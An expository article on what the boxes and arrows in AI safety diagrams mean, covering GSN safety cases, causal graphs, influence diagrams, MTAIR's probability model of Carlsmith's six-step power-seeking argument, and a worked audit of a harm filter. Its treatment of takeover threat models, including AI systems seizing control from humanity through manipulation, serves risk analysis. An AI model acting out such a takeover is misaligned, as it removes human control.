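# Formal semantics for the diagrams used in AI safety arguments

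## What gives a diagram an exact meaning

A safety argument about an AI system gives reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that the system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. Authors often draw these arguments as boxes and arrows. Some of the drawing languages they use come from statistics and decision theory, and have rules that fix what each arrow means and what follows from the whole drawing. Others come from safety engineering or whiteboard sketches, and leave more of the interpretation to the reader. As a result, a reader may take an arrow to mean more than its author intended, and trust a system for a reason that nobody has given.

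### Safety cases and their readers

The most developed kind of safety argument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it. Interest in AI safety cases grew quickly from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic.

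*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and the scope within which all this holds. A simple case might include the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, with test results as evidence.

AI developers have not yet reached the standard of the older industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) attributes the trouble to classical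 practice's assumptions of clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing.

Feakins and colleagues object instead that AI safety cases mostly argue, once a system is finished, that tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, base their safety claims on decisions they made throughout development as well as on flight tests.

Developers read a safety argument first, because they have to decide whether to go ahead, and auditors read it next. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring under the arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Regulators also read such material. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and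 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon adds the people who need the argument once a system is in use: operators who change procedures, engineers who modify the system and staff who watch for trouble in the field. They all need to learn from the argument what "adequately safe" means for this system, how the designers expect people to use it, and which claims the evidence is meant to support.

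One reason to draw a safety argument is that few of its readers are logicians. Safety cases can be long, and a diagram shows readers which claims rest on which without making them search through chapters of prose. The most common notation, goal structuring notation (GSN), breaks a safety claim, called a goal, into subgoals and then into evidence. According to the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the main benefit of this layout is that engineers, assessors and certifiers understand the argument better and so agree faster.

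The standard gives an example of the kind of debate it describes. Its diagram assigns integrity level 4 to a machine's main protection system and level 2 to the backup system. A reader who sees the two side by side can ask whether anyone has shown that these levels suit the hazards. Graydon notes, however, that some safety specialists still prefer prose.

### Four questions to put to any diagram

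Understanding a diagram takes two sets of rules. The **syntax** of a drawing language defines which symbols a diagram may contain and how an author may connect them. Its **semantics** defines what a correctly drawn diagram asserts and what follows from it. In arithmetic, "2 + + = 3" breaks the rules of syntax. "2 + 2 = 5" follows them, and we can call it false only because a semantics gives its symbols meaning.

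Four questions show how precisely a diagram's meaning is defined: what a node stands for, what claim an arrow represents, what claim a missing arrow represents, and what a reader may infer from the whole diagram.

The table compares four kinds of diagram. An informal sketch has boxes and arrows but no agreed rules. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows stand for direct causal influence between variables. An influence diagram represents a decision problem, with chance nodes for uncertain quantities, decision nodes for choices and utility nodes for what the decision-maker wants. The fourth kind, in the last row, is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

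| | A node | An arrow | A missing arrow | The whole diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal sketch | Anything: an event, a property, a worry | Some connection, which the reader has to guess | Nothing definite | Whatever the reader's own judgement supplies |
| Causal graph | A variable | The first variable may directly influence the second | It does not | Which variables must be statistically independent; which effects of an intervention the available data can reveal |
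| Influence diagram | An uncertain quantity, a decision or a utility | Into a decision: the decision-maker knows this before choosing. Into a chance node: its probabilities may depend on this | Into a decision: the decision-maker does not observe this. Into a chance node: conditional independence | The best decision, once the author supplies probabilities and utilities |
| GSN diagram | A claim, a reasoning step, a reference to evidence, or background such as an assumption | The element at the tail rests on the element at the head, or needs reading in its light | The author recorded no such support | The author's chain of reasoning, but not its truth |

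A small drawing can show how much depends on the choice of row. Content recommenders, the programs that pick which posts a person sees next, may nudge people towards more extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this worry as one of its examples. Suppose someone sketches it as three boxes in a line, "posts", "opinions" and "clicks", with an arrow from each box to the next.

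As an informal sketch, this diagram could mean several things. The first arrow might mean that posts change opinions, that they sometimes do, or only that people with certain opinions tend to see certain posts. A contributor to *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2018), a blog on causal inference, attributed the last reading to "a confused researcher", for whom an arrow records only a correlation in the data. Such a drawing may still be useful for starting a discussion, but it cannot settle one, because two people can accept the same drawing while disagreeing about how the things in it are related.

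Reading the same three boxes as a causal graph gives them a definite meaning. No arrow runs from "posts" to "clicks", so the graph means that posts affect clicks only through opinions. This is almost certainly false, because a good headline can win a click without changing anybody's mind. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) avoid this mistake in *Agent Incentives*, where their model of a recommender has clicks depend on both the posts and the user's opinions.

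The drawing's meaning changes again when it is read as an influence diagram. "Posts" becomes the recommender's decision and "clicks" its utility. Since no arrow enters "posts", the recommender chooses without knowing anything about the user. The drawing now has less to do with causes, because the arrows into chance nodes concern probability. Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that an influence diagram may contain no arrow from one variable to another even though the first causes the second. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the arrows reflect the causal structure of the agent's environment, and call the result a causal influence diagram. The picture can stay the same, but a missing arrow becomes a statement about causes instead of probabilities.

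The drawing is not well formed in GSN, because the standard requires every goal to contain a single proposition in the form of a sentence, and "posts" is not a sentence. A GSN author would have to write something like "The recommender does not shift its users' opinions" in the top box, put "Users' opinions held steady throughout the trial" below it, and end with a reference to the trial report. These arrows connect statements about the recommender, whereas the causal arrows connected things that happen to its users.

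### What a missing arrow asserts

Readers are most likely to misread the column for missing arrows, since a missing arrow looks the same in every notation. In a causal graph, most of the content is in the missing arrows. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls the substantive assumptions of such a diagram "negative causal assertions" and says they are expressed by the links left out.

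In Pearl's example, farmers fumigate the soil of an oat field to kill eelworms, small worms that attack the crop, and a researcher wants to know how much the fumigant raises the yield. The researcher cannot run a randomised experiment because the farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat. The diagram has variables for the eelworm population before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season, but no arrow from the eelworms before treatment to the yield. The missing arrow represents the assumption that the early eelworms affect the yield only through the eelworms present later. If the early eelworms had already damaged the young plants, the diagram would be wrong.

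Because the diagram makes such strong claims, Pearl can derive from it a formula for the fumigant's total effect on the yield, using only quantities that the researcher can measure in the field. The derivation also depends on what the diagram leaves out. If some hidden factor influenced both the eelworms at the end of the season and the yield, no amount of field data of this kind would reliably give the effect. Pearl is explicit that the method shows only whether the assumptions are enough to calculate the effect from the data, not whether they are true.

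Anyone drawing a causal graph therefore has a reason to include an arrow when in doubt. An extra arrow means assuming less, though it may also mean that fewer conclusions follow from the graph.

In GSN, by contrast, a missing arrow from a goal to a test report shows only that the author did not cite that report in support of that goal. The report may still be relevant, or may even contradict the claim. A small hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy whose support the author has not yet developed. The diamond describes only the state of the argument, so the marked claim may still be true.

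Under the GSN standard, when a goal rests on two subgoals, the arrows together mean that the truth of both subgoals is *sufficient* to establish the goal. An overlooked hazard can make that claim false, so omissions from the diagram matter. But the author makes the claim through the drawn arrows as a set, and no single missing arrow represents a specific denial. An auditor of a causal graph can point to a missing arrow and ask for evidence that the influence is absent, whereas an auditor of a GSN diagram has to ask whether the subgoals shown are sufficient, and the notation gives no procedure for answering. The standard states that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

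### Three meanings of "formal"

A causal graph has a formal semantics in a sense that a GSN diagram does not. But Graydon distinguishes three things that people in this field may mean when they call a safety argument "formal".

Sometimes they mean that the notation has a **specified syntax**. Under the GSN standard, a goal can be supported directly by another goal, a strategy (a description of the reasoning) or a solution (a reference to evidence), but a strategy can be supported only by goals. An arrow from a strategy to a solution is therefore an error, which software could detect without interpreting the text in the boxes.

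What counts as an error depends on the notation. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case written in claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), another graphical notation, because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. GSN permits the corresponding link from goal to solution. A link that follows the rules of either notation does not make the claim about cyberattacks more likely to be true.

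"Formal" can also mean **symbols in place of natural language**. Graydon uses the example of thrust reversers, which redirect an aircraft engine's thrust to slow the plane after landing. An engineer can write that the thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground, or ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en, where ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The symbolic version is easier for a computer to process. But someone first has to explain in ordinary words what "on_grnd" means, and nobody can tell from the formula whether the aircraft's sensor detects the ground correctly.

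The remaining sense is **deduction in place of induction**. A deductive argument is meant to guarantee that its conclusion is true if its premises are. For example, if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal. An inductive argument is meant only to make its conclusion likely, and new evidence can overturn it. Most safety arguments contain an inductive step, such as concluding that all hazards are under control because the engineers searched adequately and controlled every hazard they found. One accident from a hazard nobody had thought of would refute that conclusion.

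The argument becomes deductive if its first premise is that the engineers found *all* the hazards. Graydon observes that this only moves the uncertainty into that premise. Somebody has to show that the search missed nothing, and the only support for that is still the quality of the search.

An argument or notation can have some of these properties without the others. The argument about Socrates is deductive although it is in plain English. GSN has a written syntax, but its boxes hold ordinary sentences and its arguments usually rely on induction somewhere. Pearl's causal graphs have all three properties, at least once the diagram is taken as given. The rules for drawing them are explicit, the variables are symbols, and the conclusions follow deductively from the assumptions. Judging whether the diagram describes the oat field correctly still requires knowledge of eelworms.

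Logicians draw that last distinction by calling an argument **valid** if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and **sound** if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "Every model that passes this test is harmless; this model passed; so this model is harmless" is valid whatever the test, but it is sound only if every model that passes the test really is harmless.

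Logical terms such as "valid" need care because safety engineers also use them more loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard definition requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". If "valid" had its logical meaning there, nearly every safety case with an inductive step would fail to meet the definition.

A conclusion drawn from a causal diagram can likewise be valid but unsound if the diagram is missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to conclude that a content recommender has no incentive to change its users' opinions if its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Their diagram has no chain of arrows from the choice of posts through the users' opinions to the reward.

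## Informal box-and-arrow diagrams of AI risk

Many diagrams of AI risk lack the rules that let a reader work out what would make a causal diagram wrong. One example is the map in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which shows questions that divide researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their overseers intend. One box contains the question of whether current machine learning techniques will scale to human-level ability, and another the question of whether a catastrophic failure would be too hard to recognise in advance. The possible answers have arrows leading to other questions, to research approaches and to ways that things could go wrong.

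Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows show "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications", but "soft relations" could cover almost anything. The words in the boxes are also ambiguous. For example, Cottier and Shah say that "alignment" means getting a system to do what its overseer intends in some parts of the diagram, and only getting it to try in others. The word could therefore change meaning partway through an argument that uses both parts.

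### One arrow, five readings

One arrow on the map runs from "agentive AGI" to "humans are economically outcompeted". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental work. It is "agentive" if it is best understood as a single agent pursuing goals rather than as a collection of tools. The table lists five possible meanings of the arrow.

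| Reading | What the arrow asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Building AGI as an agent, and not as equally capable tools, makes it likelier that people lose out | People lose out just as often with the tools as with the agent, other things being equal |
| Implies | If the first AGI is an agent, people lose out without exception | The first AGI is an agent, and people stay competitive |
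| Is evidence for | Learning that the first AGI is an agent should raise one's estimate that people will lose out | In comparable industries, people lose out no more often where companies use agents |
| Comes before | Agentive AGI arrives first, and people lose out later | People lose out before anyone has built agentive AGI |
| Passes data to | The agent sends its output to the systems through which people compete, such as markets | Complete logs show no such transmission |

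The last reading is a poor fit for a map of hypotheses, but it is the usual one when an engineer draws a model connected to a monitor.

How an auditor reads the arrow can affect policy. Suppose a government is considering a ban on agentive AI. One auditor reads the arrow as causal and expects the ban to protect people's livelihoods. Another reads it as evidential and thinks that fierce competition leads companies both to build agents and to replace their staff. On that view, the arrival of agents is evidence that people will lose their jobs, but a ban would only lead companies to replace them with other software.

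The evidence reading also has no built-in direction. By the rules of probability, if learning A makes B more likely, then learning B makes A more likely, so the arrowhead shows only which way the author chose to reason.

When a reader asked why this arrow was there, one of the map's authors was no longer sure of the original reason, but their best guess was that AI systems competing with people are working against them to some extent, and that goal-directedness "enables/worsens this". This explanation is causal, but the map's warning mentions only evidence and soft relations.

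The same reader thought the arrow should point to "target loading fails", the box for failing to make an AI behave as intended. The author replied that this connection was not strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". So a missing arrow on this map may be a weak connection that the authors left out to keep the drawing readable, or it may be an oversight. Another commenter could not find an arrow from "ML scales to AGI" to "many powerful AIs" and thought there obviously should be one.

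### What a drawing shows at a glance

Clutter matters because people read a diagram partly by where things are placed. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences that contain the same information. Sentences come in a sequence, so a reader may have to search through many of them and work out what they jointly imply. A diagram arranges information by location, so whoever draws it can put related items side by side and let the reader see some of the conclusions.

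But the benefit depends on the author having used the layout in this way. Larkin and Simon add that while every diagram makes some inferences easy, "nothing ensures that these inferences must be useful". The boxes on the Cottier and Shah map were placed partly to keep the arrows tidy, and the author turned down a suggestion to move some of them because it would have cluttered the arrows. "Creeping failure" and "inconspicuous failure" are far apart on the map, which a reader could easily take to mean that they are unrelated, although one commenter thought that they overlapped strongly.

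In *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, Shimojima attributes both the benefits and the harms of diagrams to the particular ways they carry information. One of these is that a drawing can force its author to be specific. The sentence "agentive AI and economic displacement go together" leaves open whether either leads to the other. Anyone who draws the same thought with an arrow has to choose the arrow's direction, and readers may treat that choice as a considered claim.

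### Turning a map into a calculation

The commenter who missed an arrow had started to rebuild the map in software that calculates with degrees of belief. A larger team was attempting something similar. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes their model, which builds on Cottier and Shah's map and adds questions about how AI might reach human level, how fast it might then improve and how people might lose control of it. Given probabilities for the hypotheses, the model's software can calculate the implied risk of a catastrophe.

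To make this possible, the team had to settle questions the original map had left open. Each box became either a variable or a module with a smaller diagram inside it. An arrow now meant that information about one variable affects the probability estimate for another, and the team said that it need not mean causation. The arrows also could not form a loop. Cottier and Shah had described a feedback loop in which a belief that current techniques will scale leads people to look for ways to make those techniques safe, and each workable way they find is further evidence for the belief. A model without loops can include this only by splitting it into successive stages.

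Every variable then needs numbers. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* (Meyer, 2025), a thesis chapter about MTAIR and its methods, gives the textbook example of wet grass, with one arrow from rain and another from a sprinkler. The modeller has to supply the probability of wet grass in four cases: 0.99 with both, 0.80 with rain alone, 0.90 with the sprinkler alone and 0.01 with neither. A variable with five yes-or-no causes would need 32 numbers, unless the modeller could justify a simpler rule.

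MTAIR's team planned to get its numbers from experts, but realised it first had to check whether they used terms in the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes that asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive is of little use if respondents define it differently or reject the idea. The team therefore designed an exercise in which people sort cards with technical terms into groups and explain their choices. At that stage it had tried the exercise only internally and had no good way to summarise the results. It thought that the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers.

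The project did produce a working model of one argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* models the argument in Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI, which describes a path to catastrophe in six steps: (1) developers become able to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation; (2) developers have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions prove much harder to build than unsafe ones that look useful; (4) unsafe systems do great damage after deployment; (5) these systems take control from humanity; and (6) the result is a permanent catastrophe.

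Each arrow in this diagram means that the probability of the next step assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the overall risk is the product of all six probabilities. Carlsmith's numbers gave about 5%, and the median of the expert reviewers' results was 9.15%. A few results were blank because the reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem into these boxes, an objection that could not be recorded as a probability in the model.

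The model also treats uncertainty about one step as independent of uncertainty about the others, which its builders admit is probably wrong. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a path has two steps, and an assessor thinks it equally likely that the right probability for each step is 0.1 or 0.9. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average probability of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two probabilities are always both high or both low, the path has a probability of either 0.81 or 0.01, which averages 0.41. The general rule is

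E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the average and the covariance, cov, measures how far x and y rise and fall together. Leaving out the covariance has the same effect as assuming that it is zero.

The choice of what to draw as a chain can mislead readers who look only at the median risk, because they may mistake an effect of that choice for a finding about AI. In the independent version of the example, the mean stays at 0.25 but the median falls to 0.09. Similarly, when the modellers added uncertainty to Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moved. If they had instead drawn a chain of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, added uncertainty would have raised the median risk. The modellers call this change in risk an illusion, since the mean is what matters for a decision based on expected outcomes.

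Some arrows in the finished model are still informal. These arrows are dashed and connect general considerations to the estimates they should influence, but the software ignores them. An auditor who overlooked the dashes might think the calculation included those considerations.

Participants in a workshop on the model also had trouble with its boxes. One step involves a trillion dollars' worth of damage, which did not fit well with scenarios such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

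Readers may also give a precisely defined arrow a meaning that its authors rejected. Meyer, for example, describes MTAIR's diagrams as causal models and recommends such networks for judging policies. An arrow that represents only evidence can support a forecast but not a policy, just as a falling barometer reading helps predict a storm but changing the reading would not prevent it.

### When a looser drawing is enough

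Making a diagram precise also takes time and money. Meyer estimates that formalising one argument by MTAIR's methods took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), presents a system that uses language models to do this in minutes, though Meyer calls the extraction "imperfect" and the validation "preliminary". Cottier and Shah made their map in Google Drawings, so anyone with a browser could read it and object to an arrow, whereas editing MTAIR's full model required an expensive software licence.

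A loose drawing also lets people discuss ideas they cannot yet define. Cottier and Shah say that goal-directedness is "currently not formalised", and mention the view that researchers should defer judgement on agentive AGI until they understand the term better. A probability model would also need numbers, and Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for estimating catastrophic AI risk. Lohn recommends also using methods that handle uncertainty without probabilities.

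Some modellers find that breaking a risk into parts helps. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* divides a scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, into how often someone attempts it, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. Krys said these narrower questions had worked better in the team's workshops, in response to the objection that experts would do better if asked for the total risk directly. But Krys considers whether the team can reliably combine the answers into a total a separate question.

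A sketch may be the better tool for early discussion. But once a developer uses it to support a safety claim, an auditor needs to know at least what each arrow means, and a one-word label such as "causes" would often be enough.

### Signed arrows and feedback loops

In a causal loop diagram, each arrow has a plus or minus sign. A plus means that increasing the first quantity tends to increase the second, other things being equal, and a minus means that it tends to reduce the second. *Motifs and Emergent Feedback in Labeled Graphs* (Baez and Chaudhuri, 2025) traces the tradition behind these diagrams to Jay Forrester's work on supply chains, published in 1961. The diagrams are now common in fields such as public health. *Towards Compositional System Dynamics for Public Health* (Osgood, 2023) reports that modellers in that field use them before building more detailed diagrams.

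The signs multiply along a path, so two minuses make a plus. Suppose that pressure to release an AI model reduces testing (−), testing reduces incidents (−), and incidents increase the pressure to release because customers want urgent fixes (+). The product is (−)(−)(+) = +, so this is a positive feedback loop, in which extra pressure leads to still more pressure. If incidents instead make the company more cautious about releases, the last sign and the product both become minus, and the loop counteracts the original pressure.

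Two auditors who disagree about this loop know to check whether the pressure to release rises or falls after an incident. It may rise in some parts of the company and fall in others, in which case the diagram would contain two loops with opposite signs. Because the signs give only the direction of each effect, the diagram could not show which loop was stronger or how long each effect takes.

The mathematics can still help people find things they missed when they drew a diagram. Baez and Chaudhuri study how new loops appear when people join diagrams. For example, one team might draw arrows from pressure to testing and from testing to incidents, while another draws only an arrow from incidents to pressure. The combined diagram has a loop, although neither team's diagram does.

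Even with signs on its arrows, a diagram can be ambiguous. Baez and Chaudhuri point out that a missing arrow can mean either that there is no direct effect or that nobody yet knows of one. Two arrows between the same boxes might be redundant, represent separate mechanisms, or indicate a stronger effect. Users have to choose a convention and keep to it.

Recent software makes some of these choices explicit. In *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), Li, Patterson and colleagues store each diagram as data and separate its syntax from its semantics, so users can give one diagram several interpretations. The first release of CatColab, a web-based tool, included causal loop diagrams among its five modelling languages (Topos Institute, *Introducing CatColab*, 2024). Version 0.2 added arrows with delays and arrows with an undetermined sign (Topos Institute, *CatColab 0.2*, 2025). Version 0.4 added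 the ability to insert one causal loop diagram into another as a component (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.4*, 2026).

One of CatColab's interpretations turns a causal loop diagram into Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and their prey. In these equations a quantity x changes at the rate

x(r + a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …),

where r is its growth rate in isolation and each y is a quantity with an arrow into x. The sign on an arrow determines whether the matching a is positive or negative, and the user supplies its size. The computer can then plot how everything changes over time. The plot follows strictly from the diagram, the numbers and the equations, but someone still has to show that pressure to release an AI model behaves anything like a population of foxes.

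## What the arrows in a causal graph assert

An auditor can use a causal graph to work out what the logs of an AI system should look like, what would happen if someone changed the system, and whether a particular incident would have happened anyway. Each of these uses requires more assumptions than the one before it.

### Independence in the logs

A variable's **parents** are the variables with arrows into it. According to a causal graph, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's parents:

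P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the recommender drawn as posts → opinions → clicks, this gives

P(posts, opinions, clicks) = P(posts) × P(opinions | posts) × P(clicks | opinions).

The rules of probability would make this equation true for any three variables if the last factor were P(clicks | posts, opinions). The graph adds the claim that "posts" can be left out of that factor. If that claim is right, the click rate among users with the same opinions should not depend on which posts they saw. An auditor who can measure opinions can check this in the logs.

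In a larger graph, it is quicker to use **d-separation**, a test of how the arrows meet at each variable along the graph's paths. A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards.

| Pattern | Example | If the auditor ignores the middle variable | If the auditor compares cases with the same middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | posts → opinions → clicks | The ends may be related | The path is blocked |
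| Fork | filter use ← risky traffic → complaints | The ends may be related | The path is blocked |
| Collider | automatic flag → human review ← complaint | The path is blocked | The ends may be related |

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of conversations, users complain about 10%, and the two are independent. Staff review every conversation that has a flag or a complaint. Among the reviewed conversations, 10% of those with a flag also have a complaint, but all of those without a flag do, since otherwise nobody would have reviewed them. An auditor who receives only the reviewed conversations might conclude that the classifier and the users notice different problems, even though flags and complaints are independent across all conversations.

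The full rule also covers a variable's descendants, meaning everything reachable from it by following arrows forwards. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or
- a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S.

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them, and X and Y must be independent given S. According to *d-Separation* (2013), this test finds every independence that holds in all the probability distributions that fit the graph, so the arrows alone imply no others.

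A failed test does not show which part of the graph is wrong. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) counts seven assumptions in a chain of three variables: four arrows are absent, and none of the three pairs of variables has a hidden common cause. Observational data cannot test any of these assumptions separately. Together they imply that the two end variables are independent given the middle one, and if the data contradict this, at least one of the seven is false.

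### Changing the system

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It cuts every arrow into X, because X's usual causes no longer determine its value. In the formula, the factor for X disappears, and x replaces X wherever it appears in the other factors:

P(other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except X, with X = x.

This assumes that the intervention leaves the remaining factors unchanged, a property that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call modularity. They warn that it can fail in medicine, where treatment may change how patients behave or report the outcome. It could also fail for an AI system. If users learn that a filter now covers every request, they may reword their requests to get around it, and the old harm rates for filtered traffic would no longer apply.

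### A filter that seems to cause harm

In a hypothetical audit, a company runs a harm filter on part of its AI model's traffic, and the auditor has logs of 10,000 requests.

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requests | 400 harmful out of 4,000 (10%) | 200 harmful out of 1,000 (20%) |
| Low-risk requests | 10 harmful out of 1,000 (1%) | 80 harmful out of 4,000 (2%) |
| All requests | 410 harmful out of 5,000 (8.2%) | 280 harmful out of 5,000 (5.6%) |

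The filter is associated with half as much harm at each risk level but more harm overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* notes that the paradox also matters when testing data for race or gender discrimination. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) describes how teachers have come to use it to show that some problems need causal reasoning as well as statistics.

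Let R be the risk level, F the filter and H harm. Both R and F have arrows into H. Suppose the company's staff turn the filter on mainly for traffic that looks dangerous, so that there is also an arrow R → F. In this *risk-first* graph, the product is P(r) × P(f | r) × P(h | r, f). Setting the filter from outside removes the middle factor, which leaves

P(h | do(f)) = Σ P(r) × P(h | r, f),

where Σ means adding up over both risk levels. With the filter always on, the harm rate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. With it always off, the rate would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. The filter therefore halves harm. It looked bad in the raw figures because 80% of the filtered requests were high-risk, against 20% of the unfiltered ones.

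Now reverse one arrow. Perhaps users send riskier requests when they know about the filter, because they trust it to catch anything dangerous. In this *filter-first* graph, F → R replaces R → F, and the product becomes P(f) × P(r | f) × P(h | r, f). Setting the filter removes P(f), so

P(h | do(f)) = Σ P(r | f) × P(h | r, f).

This is the raw rate. The same logs now imply that turning the filter on everywhere would give a harm rate of 8.2%, compared with 5.6% with no filter. The filter still halves harm at each risk level, but it attracts enough dangerous traffic to raise the overall harm rate.

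The practical difference between the graphs is whether the auditor should adjust for risk level, meaning compare requests of the same risk and then average over the whole population. Pearl's **back-door criterion** gives a general rule. A set of variables S is enough to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y if S contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between them that starts with an arrow into X. The effect is then

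P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) × P(s),

with the sum over all values of S.

In the risk-first graph, the path F ← R → H starts with an arrow into F, so the auditor has to adjust for R. In the filter-first graph there is no such path, and R is a descendant of F, so adjusting for R would hide the harm F causes by attracting riskier requests. The auditor also can't safely adjust for everything in the log. Pearl points out that adjusting for some variables increases the bias, for example when adjusting for a collider opens a blocked path.

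### Different graphs, same data

We cannot tell from the logs which graph is right. Two graphs are **Markov equivalent** if they imply the same independences, and observational data alone cannot favour one over the other. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *uncoupled* colliders, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

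The three-variable graphs a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c are equivalent because each implies that a and c are independent given b. The collider a → b ← c instead implies that a and c are independent when b is ignored.

Both filter graphs connect every pair of variables. H is a collider in each, but not an uncoupled one, because an arrow connects its causes, R and F. The graphs are therefore equivalent, and neither implies any independence. Three variables can be fully connected without a cycle in six ways, one for each ordering, and all six graphs fit the logs perfectly. Timing rules out the four in which harm comes before the filter or the risk level. The auditor needs something other than these logs to choose between the remaining two.

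The company could run an experiment, tossing a coin to decide when the filter runs. The filter's usual causes would then no longer affect whether it runs, so the raw harm rates would show its effect. Those rates should be near 5.5% with the filter and 11% without it if the risk-first graph is right, or near 8.2% and 5.6% if the filter-first graph is right.

But the company has to toss the coin before users decide what to send, for instance once a week for the whole service, and users must know the result. If it tosses a coin for each request after the request arrives, that request's risk level is already fixed. The trial would then show the filter halving harm even if the filter's reputation were attracting dangerous requests.

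The auditor could also measure a fourth variable. Suppose school holidays bring in more high-risk requests but have no direct effect on the filter or on harm. In the risk-first graph, holidays → R → F is a chain, so the filter should run more often during holidays. In the filter-first graph, holidays → R ← F is an uncoupled collider, so the filter should run equally often whether or not it is a holiday. The auditor can check this without an experiment, but the check is only valid if holidays don't affect the filter in some other way, such as through a change of staff.

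### When effects cancel out

If the filter runs just as often in holidays as in term time, the auditor can conclude that there is no chain from holidays to the filter only by also assuming **faithfulness**. Under this assumption, the data contain no independences except those that the graph implies by d-separation.

Faithfulness fails when effects cancel out. If the filter in the risk-first graph runs on about 70.4% of high-risk requests and 29.6% of low-risk ones, and nothing else changes, the harm rate is 7.3% both with and without the filter. An auditor who looked only at filter use and harm would see no correlation between them, although the filter still halves harm.

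An exact cancellation like this would be a remarkable coincidence if nobody had chosen the numbers. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves more generally that, among the distributions that fit a given graph, the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense, meaning they never fill even a small region. But people choose many of the numbers in an AI system. Staff who adjusted the filter until filtered and unfiltered traffic had the same harm rate would produce the cancellation on purpose.

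Near-cancellations are also a problem because data is limited. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) generated random graphs with ten variables, about two neighbours for each, and random arrow strengths. In about 90% of cases, at least one pair of variables that were not d-separated had a correlation of less than 0.01, sometimes after adjusting for other variables. An auditor would need roughly 40,000 records to distinguish such a correlation from zero. Real systems may not resemble these random graphs, but the result is a reason to be cautious about software that learns causal graphs from data by testing for independence.

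An auditor who only wants to test someone else's graph does not need to assume faithfulness. If the graph implies an independence that the data clearly contradict, the graph is wrong.

### Hidden causes and feedback

The calculation for the risk-first graph also assumes that the graph includes every common cause of the filter and harm. If engineers turned the filter on wherever they had disabled an older safeguard, filtered traffic would be more dangerous for a reason other than its risk level, and the adjusted figures might understate the filter's benefit. The three columns in the log could be the same whether or not engineers had done this.

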